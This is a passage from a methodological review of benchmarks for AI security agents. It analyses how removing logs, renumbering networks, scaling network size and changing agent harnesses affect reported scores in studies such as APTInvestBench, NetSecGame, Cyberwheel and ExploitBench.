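Both models had the same logs, so $R/N$ is identical. MiniMax-M3 cited a slightly larger share of the evidence it found, so its lower score comes entirely from finding less, and its searches are the first thing to improve. GPT-6 Astra has more to gain from better reporting than from better searches, because it found but did not cite evidence for 76 actions and did not find evidence for 68.

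The main study tested eleven models in OpenAI's Codex harness. On average, they found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions and cited it for 25.0%. Citation coverage, $K/R$, ranged from 4.0% to 48.2%. The agents searched well beyond the leads they were given. With the full logs, the prescribed searches on those leads returned sufficient evidence for only 16.4% of the provable actions, while GPT-6 Astra reached 80.3% after its own investigation.

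These measures have some weaknesses. An action counts as found if the interface returned the identifiers of the necessary records, even if the agent saw only a shortened preview. A citation counts only if the agent attaches it to a stage of the attack. In the 2019 APT27 intrusion, GPT-6 Astra got no credit for one of 13 actions because it cited a necessary record in its description of a process rather than under an attack stage. Counting citations elsewhere in the reports too raised coverage by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points in the four harnesses that Wang and colleagues compared.

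Over-citation matters more, because the coverage score does not penalise it. With MiniMax-M3 as the model, Ref-ReAct had the highest coverage of the four harnesses, at 32.3%, but it cited 15.0 records for every action it supported, compared with 7.1 for Codex. When citations were randomly removed so that all the reports had the same number, Ref-ReAct dropped from first to last. Coverage also does not measure whether the agent described the records correctly. In one report, the agent claimed that a program made contact every ten minutes, but the two connections it cited were 75 minutes apart.

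### How gains can hide losses

To measure the effect of removing network logs, Wang and colleagues compared each model's run on the full logs with its run on the endpoint logs. Six intrusions had usable runs from all eleven models. They contain 41 actions provable in both conditions, which gives $11 \times 41 = 451$ pairs of a model and an action. In this table, "supported" means the report cited a witness.

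| | Supported with endpoint logs | Unsupported with endpoint logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported with full logs | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Unsupported with full logs | 37 | 290 | 327 |
| Total | 117 | 334 | 451 |

Removing the network logs lowers citation coverage only slightly, from 124/451 (27.5%) to 117/451 (25.9%), because gains offset most of the losses. Of the 124 actions that the models had supported with the full logs, 44 (35.5%) lost their support, while 37 other actions gained it. In an actual incident, these gains would not make up for the losses. If a report gains evidence of how the attacker got in but loses evidence of which file they planted, the response team may leave the file where it is.

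In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's searches of the endpoint logs never returned a complete witness. In the other 12, they returned one, but the report did not cite it.

The pooled loss of about a third also hides large differences between models. The three models with the best overall coverage (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) lost only 5 of their 55 supported actions between them, while the other eight lost 39 of 69, more than half. MiniMax-M3 fell from 19 supported actions with the full logs to 9 with the endpoint logs, and supported no new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 10 to 18, but only five actions appeared in both sets.

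Removing logs can even improve results. The eleven models supported 62 of 154 pairs with network logs only, up from 53 with the full logs, probably because they had fewer irrelevant records to search. This comparison covers only 14 actions from four intrusions.

### When the evidence stays the same

An action may be provable in both conditions but harder to prove in one, for example because its most obvious witness was in the network logs. Wang and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison, using only actions whose witnesses and other records listed as relevant are identical in the full and endpoint logs. They selected these actions without looking at the agents' results, and 45 of the 75 qualified. The network logs contain no listed evidence for these 45, so removing those logs takes away nothing the agent would need to cite.

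All the models had usable runs for 32 of these actions. MiniMax-M3 found evidence for 62.5% of them with the full logs and 40.6% with the endpoint logs, while all five GPT models found evidence for more of them with the endpoint logs. GPT-5.6 Terra rose slightly, from 65.6% with the full logs to 68.8% with the endpoint logs, but its citation coverage fell from 40.6% to 28.1%. In the separate comparison of harnesses, all four had lower citation coverage with the endpoint logs.

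For example, both sets of logs contain the two records that identify the creator of the file `error2.aspx`. With the full logs, an agent using MiniMax-M3 in the Ref-ReAct harness found both by searching the host's records, before it had seen any network records. When it had only the endpoint logs, it queried a web-access log that was not there and never found the two records. It had a list of the available log sources, so it had enough information to avoid that query.

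This looks like tuning to one environment, with the agent following a routine that suits one company's logs, but the search may also have become harder even though the evidence was intact. The leads stay the same in every condition, even if the records behind them are gone. One lead in this intrusion was a web request, so removing the network logs may have removed the records connecting that lead to the evidence. An evaluator could test this explanation by choosing only leads whose records survive in both conditions.

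### How much of the turnover is chance

The two runs in each comparison are separate investigations, so some actions would gain or lose support even if the logs did not change. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run supports pair $i$, and suppose that removing logs has no effect on it. Between two independent runs, the expected number of losses and the expected number of gains are then both

$$\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i).$$

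For instance, if an agent has a 60% chance of supporting each of 100 actions, its first run will support about 60. A second run under identical conditions, including the same logs, will fail to support about 24 of those 60 (a 40% loss) and will support about 24 others.

The 44 losses and 37 gains across the eleven models are close to what chance would produce. Based on these totals alone, removing the network logs might have had no effect on how well the models investigate. The study's confidence intervals can't resolve this, because Wang and colleagues calculated them by resampling the incidents and note that they don't measure variation between repeated runs. The study doesn't compare two runs on the same logs.

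Matched benign removal is the closest substitute for a repeat because it removes only harmless records. Under this condition, the eleven models lost 21 of 81 supported actions (25.9%), compared with 35.5% without the network logs. The four harnesses lost 36 of 88 (40.9%), compared with 68.2%. Much of the turnover may therefore be unrelated to missing evidence. But subtracting one percentage from the other would not give the true effect, because the comparisons involve different actions and removing harmless records can itself change what a search returns.

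When harmless records were removed, the eleven models no longer supported 21 of the 81 actions they had supported before. They failed to find evidence for 5 of these, and for the other 16 they found the evidence but did not cite it. When the network logs were removed, they failed to find evidence for 32 of 124 actions. Chance differences in what agents cite could explain most of the losses from removing harmless records, but not those from removing the network logs. This suggests that removing a whole log source affects which evidence agents find, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

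MiniMax-M3's results are further evidence of a real effect. Without the network logs, it lost 60 supported actions and gained 5 across the four harnesses. Chance alone should have produced about as many gains as losses. But actions in the same run are not independent, because one bad early decision can make an agent miss several of them. In Ref-ReAct, the same model also lost 14 actions and gained none when only harmless records were removed. All the comparisons use the same full-log runs as their baseline, so an unusually good baseline run would make every other condition look like a loss.

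As with rewritten challenges, the direct control would be a repeat run on the unchanged logs. Wang and colleagues have some data close to this, because they also ran five MiniMax models with a much higher token limit. Four of the models stayed below the standard limit in both sets of runs, so the higher limit should have made little difference to them. Comparing the two sets action by action for those four would give a first estimate of ordinary variation, though a rough one, because they are the weakest models in the study and support few actions in any run.

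### Other ways of varying the evidence

A missing log source sometimes limits the score an agent can reach. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses logs into summaries, retrieves the relevant ones and has a language model answer questions about the intrusion. In one malware case, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 recovered all the reference answers. Alerts from the intrusion detector Suricata would have been enough for only 40% of them, because the user's account, the computer's name and the website where the infection began appear only in other logs. With those alerts alone, $R/N$ in the decomposition above is 0.4, and no improvement to the agent could raise its score beyond that.

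Unlike the ten intrusions in *APTInvestBench*, the case also requires linking sources. Suricata identifies the infected machine by its address, and the authentication logs show who was using that address. Across 17 such cases, Cadet and colleagues varied how many summaries the model received for each question. With one summary, GPT-4o recovered 46% of the answers and Claude Sonnet 4 39%. With seven, GPT-4o recovered 69% and Claude 94%. Which model did better therefore depended on how much evidence the system supplied, even though the logs always contained every source.

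When a step goes undetected, it can be hard to tell whether the log source is insufficient or the detector missed the evidence. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, staged seven attacks that begin with tampered software and released the logs as the SynthChain dataset. They then used a fixed set of rules, with no language model, to search for up to five broad steps in each attack. The best single source yielded 39.1% of the expected steps, and all the sources together yielded 48.1%. When the researchers examined 14 missing steps by hand, they found that the rules had been too cautious and missed evidence in ten cases, and that the evidence was ambiguous in the other four. A list of witnesses avoids this problem because it defines what the logs can prove separately from any program that searches them.

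SynthChain also illustrates why the attack actions must stay the same. Tan and colleagues report that combining two complementary sources improves reconstruction by a factor of about 1.6, which matches the ratio of 63.6% for the best pairs of sources to 39.1% for the best single sources. However, the figure for pairs covers three attacks and the figure for single sources covers six, so part of the improvement may come from which attacks were included. The best pairs even appear to beat the full set of logs, which reaches 48.1% across all seven attacks.

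An evaluator can also add distractions while leaving the evidence in place. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 23 recorded attacks in three versions: one with only the core evidence, one with some background activity, and one with a broader sample of the original logs. For short attacks, GPT-5.5's searches reached evidence for every step in the first version and 83% of steps in the third. For Qwen3 32B, the figure fell from 100% to 43%. Each model ran once per case, so some of the difference may again be due to chance.

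Like Wang and colleagues, *DiagChain* distinguishes between finding evidence and using it. Llama 4 Scout found 72.0% of the relevant evidence but cited only 34.1% in the steps of its reports, while GLM-5.2 found 67.1% and cited 59.8%. *DiagChain* also requires the steps to be in the right order, and the best model got only 39.6% of the 849 steps entirely right. In one incident, GPT-5.5 found and cited all nine relevant records but placed one event two positions too early, which made three of the nine steps count as failures. The coverage score in *APTInvestBench* ignores order, so it would have given the same report full marks.

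## Changing the network while the task and interface stay the same

Rewriting or removing logs tests how an agent handles different records of the same network. An agent deployed at a second company also faces a different network, with its own addresses, services, layout and size. To test transfer to a new network, an evaluator changes the environment $E$ but keeps the agent's goal, permitted actions and observation format the same. Starting with the smallest change makes sense, because a lower score after a large change has many possible causes.

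### New addresses in the same network

Administrators sometimes renumber their machines, which changes the addresses but not how an attack works. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses renumbering to test offensive agents in the NetSecGame simulator. The simulated company has five office machines and five servers, with a firewall between the two groups. The attacker starts on a random office machine and has 100 steps to find the server with the valuable data, take control of it and copy the data to a machine on the internet.

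The researchers made six versions of this network that differ only in their addresses, and used five for training and the sixth for testing. DQN and DDQN are standard reinforcement-learning methods that estimate the value of each possible action. MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which look for a starting point that lets an agent adapt to a new network after a little practice. ReAct prompts a language model, here OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to reason about a written description of the situation and then choose an action. In LLM-BERT, the same model writes the analysis, but smaller models trained on ReAct's logs choose the action.

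| Agent | What it works from | Win rate, familiar addresses | Win rate, new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Text with addresses | Shown only in a chart | 95.1% |
| Role-based Q-learning | Roles instead of addresses | 95% reached in four of five training runs | 65.5% |
| LLM-BERT | Text with addresses | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| MAML | 12 features without addresses | 35–42% late in training | 40.0% |
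| Random choice | Nothing | Not given | 6.0% |
| DQN (two versions) | The same 12 features | 25.2% and 35.4% | 2–3% |
| Reptile | The same 12 features | Unstable | 2.8% |
| DDQN | Numerical encoding of the text | 100% or 0% (see below) | 0% |

### Why addresses mislead some agents

Basic Q-learning keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. Suppose an agent has learned that when it controls 192.168.2.3 and knows of a file server at 192.168.1.2, it should attack the file server. After renumbering, the same two machines are 10.9.8.3 and 10.9.7.2. The table has no entry for that situation, so the agent has to start learning again.

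The role-based agent replaces each address with a description before learning. Its table records the situation as "a machine I control, and an unknown machine that offers file sharing", which stays the same after renumbering. When the agent chooses an action, a translator looks for a machine that fits the description and fills in its real address. If several machines fit, the translator typically picks one at random, so the agent may waste steps on the wrong one.

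A neural network can handle new situations only if they resemble ones it was trained on. DDQN uses a pretrained encoder to turn the full text of its observation, including addresses, into a list of numbers. When Ondřej and colleagues encoded states from the same scenario under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters, so changing the addresses made the same network look different to DDQN.

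The argument for leaving out addresses can be made exact. Let $g$ be a renumbering, and let $go$ and $ga$ be an observation and an action with every address replaced accordingly. An agent $\pi$ ignores addresses if

$$\pi(ga \mid go) = \pi(a \mid o)$$

for every observation and action. If nothing else about the network has changed, every course of events is then as likely after renumbering as before, and the agent's true win rate must stay the same. This gives the evaluator a useful check. If an agent that supposedly ignores addresses does much worse after renumbering, then addresses are reaching it indirectly, the networks differ in some other way, or the two scores come from different agents.

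DQN's scores probably differ because they come from different agents. Its 12 features describe things such as the number of services on a machine and how far the attack has progressed, and none contains an address. The agents that scored 25.2% and 35.4% were trained and tested on a single network, whereas those that scored 2–3% had trained on five. With exploration switched off, the simpler of the two five-network agents did worse than random choice even on familiar addresses. Its training had evidently gone wrong, so its low score is poor evidence that renumbering breaks agents.

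The role-based agent also lost about 30 points, which is more than it should have lost if the argument is right. Training stopped as soon as a run reached 95%, so a lucky evaluation may have inflated the starting score. The role names also include a sequential number, as in `host0`, and renumbering might change which machine gets which number.

The paper reports a 100% win rate for DDQN in all five training networks, but its later analysis of the agent's behaviour contradicts this, giving a win rate of zero on a familiar network. The agent trained on the five networks one after another, so it may have forgotten the earlier ones. If so, it would have failed on some old addresses as well as the new ones.

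### What the language models' results show

ReAct has the best result, 95.1%, but the paper gives its win rates on the five training networks only as a chart, so its drop can't be calculated from the published numbers. ReAct did not train on any of the networks, so all six were equally new to it. For such an agent, the variation between address sets is more informative than a drop.

This variation appears to be large. While collecting training data for LLM-BERT, ReAct won 142, 179, 186, 184 and 199 games on the five networks. If it played the same number of games on each, it played at least 199 per network and won at most 71% (142/199) on the first. Its win rate on the test network would then be at least 23 percentage points higher than on the first network, which differed only in its addresses.

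Ondřej and colleagues report the 95% win rate with a spread of ±22 points, which they suggest reflects sensitivity to chance events. But any series of wins and losses with a 95.1% win rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.951 \times 0.049} \approx 0.22$, so the spread adds no information beyond the win rate. The standard error over 263 games is about 1.3 points. Like the interval for The Last Ones, it applies only to further runs in the same network.

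LLM-BERT's win rate hardly changed, but its wins took 29.2 steps on the new addresses and 12.9 on the familiar ones. With a limit of 30 steps instead of 100, its win rate might have been much lower on the new addresses. The familiar network was also the one on which ReAct had won most often and with the fewest useful actions per win. Part of the difference may therefore come from an easy baseline, and an average over all five training networks would have been safer.

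Comparisons between agents are harder still, because the agents had unequal advantages. MAML's 40.0% score came after 150 practice games on the test network, while the role-based agent and the language models had no practice there. The language models had learned about computers and attacks from their training text, and ReAct's prompt contained the rules of the game and examples of valid actions. The role-based agent used hand-written filters to discard pointless actions. Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge these differences and present the study as a comparison of complete designs. The results can help someone choose among those designs, but they do not show that pretraining handles new addresses better than role mapping does. Running MAML without its practice games would at least show how much the practice contributed.

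### Addresses belong to both environment and observation

Addresses are part of the network, since routes and firewall rules depend on them. The agent also sees addresses and has to write them in its commands, so renumbering changes both $E$ and $O$.

An evaluator can change only $O$ by putting a translator between the agent and an unchanged network. The translator shows the agent invented addresses and converts them back in its commands. If addresses serve only as names, the agent observes the same thing as it would after real renumbering. In real networks, addresses often do more than name machines. An address may show that a machine is outside the company, machines with neighbouring addresses may belong to one department, and an old firewall rule may still refer to an address that now belongs to a different machine. If an evaluator runs both tests and the agent copes with invented addresses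 but fails after real renumbering, the renumbering changed something in the network besides the names.

The role-based agent already contains such a translator, and Ondřej and colleagues note that any agent could use it. Sensitivity to addresses can therefore be a fault in the harness that engineers can fix without retraining the model.

### From 15 machines to 1,010

A larger network gives a defender more machines to watch and more possible actions. Doppalapudi and colleagues tested defenders on simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts in Cyberwheel, an environment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A scripted attacker starts on a random machine and works towards disrupting a server.

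The defence has two roles. Every five steps, a planner chooses which subnet, or section of the network, to defend. At every step, an executor places a decoy there, isolates a machine or does nothing. Six language models first served as the planner with an executor trained by reinforcement learning, and then filled both roles. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker took over another machine, so lower is better.

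| Defender | Planner only: 15 / 100 / 1,010 hosts | Both roles: 15 / 100 / 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5 / 14.8 / 11.2 | 10.6 / 17.9 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 / 13.4 / 11.8 | 7.1 / 7.0 / 4.6 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (security model) | 4.4 / 11.4 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 10.2 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 / 10.5 / 11.8 | 2.1 / 2.3 / 1.2 |
| Trendyol-70B (security model) | 6.9 / 9.2 / 13.1 | 1.3 / 8.7 / 14.5 |
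| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 / 12.0 / 11.8 | 1.2 / 1.4 / 1.0 |
| Both roles trained by reinforcement learning | – | 5.3 / 14.9 / 18.0 |

With Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, the attacker made little progress at any network size and disrupted its target in at most 0.1% of steps. Trendyol-70B did almost as well on 15 hosts, but its defence broke down on larger networks. Testing only on the small network would have made the two models look nearly equal. Foundation-Sec-8B, which is also specialised for security, improved on the largest network, so specialisation did not have a consistent effect.

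The trained defence got worse as the network grew, but the researchers trained it separately for each network size, so the decline is not a failure to transfer. To measure transfer, they would have had to run the controller trained on 100 hosts in the 1,010-host network.

Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that a language model brings limited gains as the planner, and that capable models help much more when they also execute. The planner-only results are less clear. On the largest network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B have identical figures on all three of the study's measures. An exact match between such different models is unlikely unless they all chose the same subnets or the trained executor behaved the same way whatever they chose. On the smallest network, the attacker disrupted its target in 16.5% of steps when Llama-3.3-70B was the planner, up from 1.2%. The executor was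 trained with a different planner, and the mismatch may have caused the increase. The researchers propose pairing a trained planner with a language-model executor as a next step, which would help to separate these explanations.

The results for models in both roles also have limits. Each configuration played 20 games with one shared random seed, against one scripted attacker. The study has no do-nothing defender as a baseline, so it is unclear how much harder a larger network is to defend. Several models did better on 1,010 hosts than on 100, which suggests that difficulty did not rise with size. The published measures also omit the disruption a defender causes, so a model that isolated machines freely could still look good in the table, even though Cyberwheel's reward penalises isolating a healthy machine. The study varied network size and left tests on unfamiliar layouts to future work.

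### Learned defenders on unfamiliar layouts

Researchers had spent years trying to make trained defenders less dependent on one network before they tested language models. Dudman and Bull (2025) describe the first obstacle, a fixed input size, in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. A typical defender receives a list containing a few numbers for each machine, and its neural network has exactly one input for each number. Adding a machine makes the list too long, and the defender cannot run.

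A new layout can hurt a defender's performance even when the list still fits. Much of the early evidence comes from the CAGE challenges, public competitions in which teams submit defenders for a simulated network. In the second challenge, every team defended the same small company network, and hierarchical defenders did best, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, whose team came second, then tested their own defenders in unseen networks. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), they found that all of them did worse, by an amount that depended on what had changed. The defenders were sensitive to information about the hosts and to the route the attacker took. They also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against, so a drop in score does not necessarily mean that the new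 test is harder.

A common remedy is to describe each machine separately instead of putting them all in one list. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) treats every machine as an "entity", so the observation can grow or shrink with the network. With suitable training, the agent should handle any layout made of familiar entity types. Graph neural networks also use the connections between machines. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommends both approaches for networks whose layout varies.

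Some evidence suggests that these designs work. Ondřej and colleagues list eleven earlier studies of attackers and defenders, eight of which included full tests on unseen networks. In one, a graph-based defender transferred between variants of the second CAGE network, while a standard neural network needed retraining. In another, agents trained in the NASimEmu simulator, with a new network in every game, could handle new scenarios and also ran in an emulated network. However, only five of the eight reported numerical results, and many changed several things at once, such as the number of machines and the location of the target.

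Dudman and Bull took a related approach with TERLA, an add-on for existing defenders. It represents the network as a graph and condenses the graph into 70 numbers, regardless of how many machines there are. The agent chooses among five actions that refer to machines by description, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a separate program finds the matching machine. This resembles the role mapping in NetSecGame.

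TERLA was tested in the fourth CAGE challenge, where five defenders protect separate parts of a network. Four of the parts have up to 16 hosts each, and one has up to 48. The best possible score is zero, and all other scores are negative.

| Defence | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | −6,650 |
| Five standard agents | −2,825 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five parts | −2,048 |

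The single agent's results show that one set of weights can defend networks of different sizes, but they don't show transfer to an unseen network, because the agent trained on the same five parts it defended in the test. Its advantage over the five separate agents may come from having five times as much training experience. A direct test of transfer would reserve the 48-host part for evaluation.

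In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) present a method that adjusts a trained defender's choices to suit an operator's priorities, such as keeping data confidential. They report that the method generalises across networks of 16 to 61 hosts. However, they trained separate defenders for each size, so the result shows that the method can be applied again at each size, not that a defender trained on 16 hosts can protect 61.

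### Building networks in which the attack still works

Testing an agent on twenty layouts requires twenty networks in which the same attack is possible. *ARENA*'s environment generator relies on separating what the attack requires from what the evaluator may vary. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured how much of a network can be specified from public threat data.

One study's main source was the machine-readable ATT&CK catalogue. All 691 current entries for techniques used against company networks list a platform, such as Windows or Linux, but the field for more detailed system requirements is always blank. Of the 784 malicious programs and tools listed, 97.6% have no version number. Only 5 of the 52 campaign records identify a specific vulnerability. Even the most detailed record, of an attack on Microsoft SharePoint servers, omits the exact product version and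 the network layout.

These gaps are understandable, since the catalogue exists to describe what attackers do and not to serve as building instructions. The full incident reports behind it may contain more detail. But whoever builds a test network from the catalogue has to make up much of it. Across 20 campaign profiles, Barbieri and colleagues traced the origin of 139 elements of the test environments:

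| Origin of the element | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the threat data | 34 | 24.5% |
| Implied by the data and made specific by the software | 23 | 16.5% |
| Chosen by the analyst | 82 | 59.0% |

The data supported every choice of platform, but analysts had chosen all the network layouts, all the planted files, and 22 of the 23 software items. So a security agent tested in only one such network may be adapting largely to one analyst's choices.

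The AutoSUT software generates variants by keeping the supported elements fixed and changing only the others. It computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from all the fixed elements, and rejects any variant whose fingerprint differs from the original's. In one example, the researchers replaced OpenSSH with Dropbear, another remote-login program. In another, they replaced the web server Apache with Nginx. The same attack steps ran to completion in both versions of each network.

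A variant can keep the same fingerprint and still be invalid, because the attack may depend on conditions missing from the threat data. In the remote-login example, the data showed only that the three machines ran Linux, but the attack also needed a guessable password and a route between the machines. Changing either would have made the attack impossible without altering the fingerprint. For the APT41 DUST campaign, the researchers produced variants with matching fingerprints but did not run the attack, because the data pointed to Linux while most of the techniques were for Windows. Evaluators therefore need to keep the attack's unstated requirements fixed too, and run a reference attack in every variant.

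Language models can write variants quickly, but many of the variants are faulty. Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, had a model write configuration files for NASim, a network attack simulator. They made 25 attempts with each of three methods. About 40% of the files were valid when the model filled in a template, 55% when it worked from a prompt alone, and 70% when it adapted a working example. With so few attempts, the order of the last two methods is uncertain. A common fault was a mismatch between the network's connections and its firewall rules, which NASim requires for both directions of every connection. Telling the model to correct an error and remember the corrected file made later files worse. Discarding faulty files and restarting from a fixed example worked better.

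A file that loads can still describe a much easier or harder network. Kampakis and colleagues ran attack scripts on five generated networks, using scripts written by a language model that could see the configurations. One script succeeded in every run on four of the networks but in only 66.7% of runs on the fifth. Another script's success rate ranged from 58.2% to 90.2% across the networks. If an agent scored 30 points lower on one of these networks than on another, the difference in difficulty could be the reason.

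For a defender, the simplest adjustment is to measure how bad things get without one. Dudman and Bull express each score as an improvement on doing nothing. If $R$ is the defender's score, $R_0$ is the score with no defence, and zero is perfect, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = 1 - \frac{R}{R_0}.$$

The five standard agents in the study reach an effectiveness of $1 - 2{,}825/6{,}650 \approx 58\%$, and the single TERLA agent reaches 69%. If a defender scores −2,000 in a network where doing nothing scores −4,000, and −3,000 in another where doing nothing scores −9,000, its raw score is lower in the second network but its effectiveness rises from 50% to 67%. This adjustment is incomplete because a perfect score may be achievable in one network and impossible in the other. Running a strong reference defender with full knowledge of each network would give a more realistic upper limit.

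## Measuring what the harness and tuning contribute

An agent's score in any network or on any set of logs depends on both its model and its harness, and developers can tune either. An evaluator can measure the harness's contribution by changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed. The evaluator can also check whether tuning carries over by tuning the agent in one setting, freezing it and testing it in another.

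### One model in several harnesses

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, ran nine models on 41 known bugs in the V8 JavaScript engine, using up to three harnesses:

- The bare harness gives every model the same prompt, six tools and 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. It offers no advice during the run.
- The coaching harness adds three kinds of message. It asks the agent to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate its progress once 75% of the turns are gone, and to continue if it stops early.
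- The vendor harness is the command-line tool from the model's own developer. Only GPT-5.5 had this test, in OpenAI's Codex.

A program grades how far each submission got. The table shows how many bugs each model used to gain limited control, inside the sandbox that V8 uses to contain damage, and how many it used to gain full control. Each model had three attempts per bug, and the score combines everything it achieved in them.

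| Model | Bare: limited / full | Coaching: limited / full | Vendor: limited / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 / 18 | 37 / 16 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 / 0 | 8 / 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 20 / 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 0 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | – |

In the bare harness, Gemini gained limited control of slightly more bugs than GPT-5.5. With coaching, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 8. The reasons are uncertain. Agents get credit only for what they submit, so the reminders may have led GPT-5.5 to submit work it would otherwise have left ungraded. In Gemini's runs, failed connections to the model became about three times as common under coaching and ended attempts early, so some of its loss may be unrelated to how it responded to advice.

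In Codex, the vendor harness, GPT-5.5 achieved full control on one bug in one of three attempts. In the bare harness, it completed every stage but the last on that bug, also in one attempt, so luck could explain the difference. The effect on cost is clearer. An attempt cost about $10 on average in Codex and $51 in the bare harness.

A harness that is identical for every model can still suit one better than another, as the coaching did, so Lee and Brumley go a little too far when they attribute all differences between models in the bare harness to the models themselves. But Mythos Preview achieved full control on 18 bugs without special help, and changing the harness never shifted that count by more than two for any model.

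In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran a single mid-range model in five harnesses on 33 *Cybench* challenges. It solved 15 in Claude Code, 15 in Codex and 10 in Mistral Vibe. It solved 10 in GCAI and 7 in CAI, both from the researchers' own company. The four harnesses other than Mistral Vibe solved 17 different challenges between them, and 19 when the agents could exchange findings during the run. The researchers conclude that the best harness is a combination of dissimilar ones.

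Their totals suggest that the harnesses were less complementary than this. Claude Code solved 15 of the 17 challenges, and only GCAI solved the other two, so Codex, which also solved 15, must have solved the same ones as Claude Code, and CAI's seven were among them. The paper's text names 12 challenges that GCAI solved, but its results table gives 10, so the totals may need correcting. Each harness also ran only once. Four runs of Claude Code might together have solved more than 15 challenges, and an evaluator would need that figure to judge what using different harnesses adds.

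CAI's low score may be partly due to its limit of 100 turns per run. It issued about 12 commands per challenge, compared with about 250 for Claude Code. A language model had repeatedly rewritten GCAI, keeping only versions that scored higher on *Cybench* items. Even with this tuning to the benchmark, GCAI solved fewer challenges than two general coding tools.

### Changing one part of the harness at a time

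Swapping whole harnesses cannot show which part matters. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, changed the prompt and the background information separately. Their agents searched the code of a working product for unpublished vulnerabilities. The minimal prompt contained only a request for security problems. The engineered prompt added a role, a list of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third version added a call graph, a map of which functions call which. The table gives confirmed vulnerabilities per run, averaged over two runs.

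| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The paper's main result compares the first column of figures with the last. With findings weighted by severity, the gain is 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5, so weaker models seem to benefit more from the harness. But the middle column shows that the engineered prompt helped all four models and that adding the call graph to it helped only Gemma, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge. Someone who read only the main result might buy code-mapping software when a better prompt would have helped more.

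GLM's figures need particular caution. Its runs cost about $71 each with the engineered prompt, but only $24 with the same prompt and the call graph. The agent evidently did much more work without the call graph, and the wording of the prompt may have had little to do with it. Results also varied considerably between runs, and a model's yield with the minimal prompt could shift by a third.

Galea Curmi and Wilde then tried the call graph on 21 CyberGym tasks, all from C and C++ projects. Each of the four models found more of the target vulnerabilities with it, but only one or two more. The test is too small to establish the size of the effect for any model.

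### When the harness makes the decisions

A harness can also do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a data-collection task outside security. The agent must download every page of a mock trade database, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean set of records. In the benchmark's original harness, fixed code does all of this and the model only fills in a few details.

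Seven models working in that harness submitted byte-identical files. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model had scored 96.8, and Kimi and Claude had both scored 97.5. When Zhang and colleagues let the models make all the decisions and checked the records against the true ones, four models scored 1.00, GPT-4o scored 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 scored zero.

They also had to replace the scoring program, which checked only the form of a submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Under the old scoring, Llama would have earned about half marks even though every record it submitted was wrong.

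However, removing the harness's help can add clerical work that affects the score. In an intermediate version, where fixed code handled the paging and file writing, Llama collected about 83% of the records. It failed to produce a usable set when it had to write out all the records itself, so its score of zero reflects difficulty with that work as well as poor decisions.

Zhang and colleagues propose a condition for interpreting a score. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a benchmark claims to test and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A score can count as evidence of the model's capability only if

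$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}.$$

Otherwise, the evaluator should return the missing decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a decision that every model makes the same way doesn't distinguish between them. In the intermediate version, the models could skip a failed request instead of retrying it, but never did in 120 runs.

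In security, the condition matters for harnesses that translate a model's plans into commands. *Incalmo* (2025) describes one for attacks on networks with many machines. The model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as moving to another machine, and separate agents carry them out. For some tasks, the agent is an ordinary program that looks up a known vulnerability in a library and applies the matching exploit. The accompanying benchmark, MHBench, has 40 network environments, many with 22 to 50 hosts.

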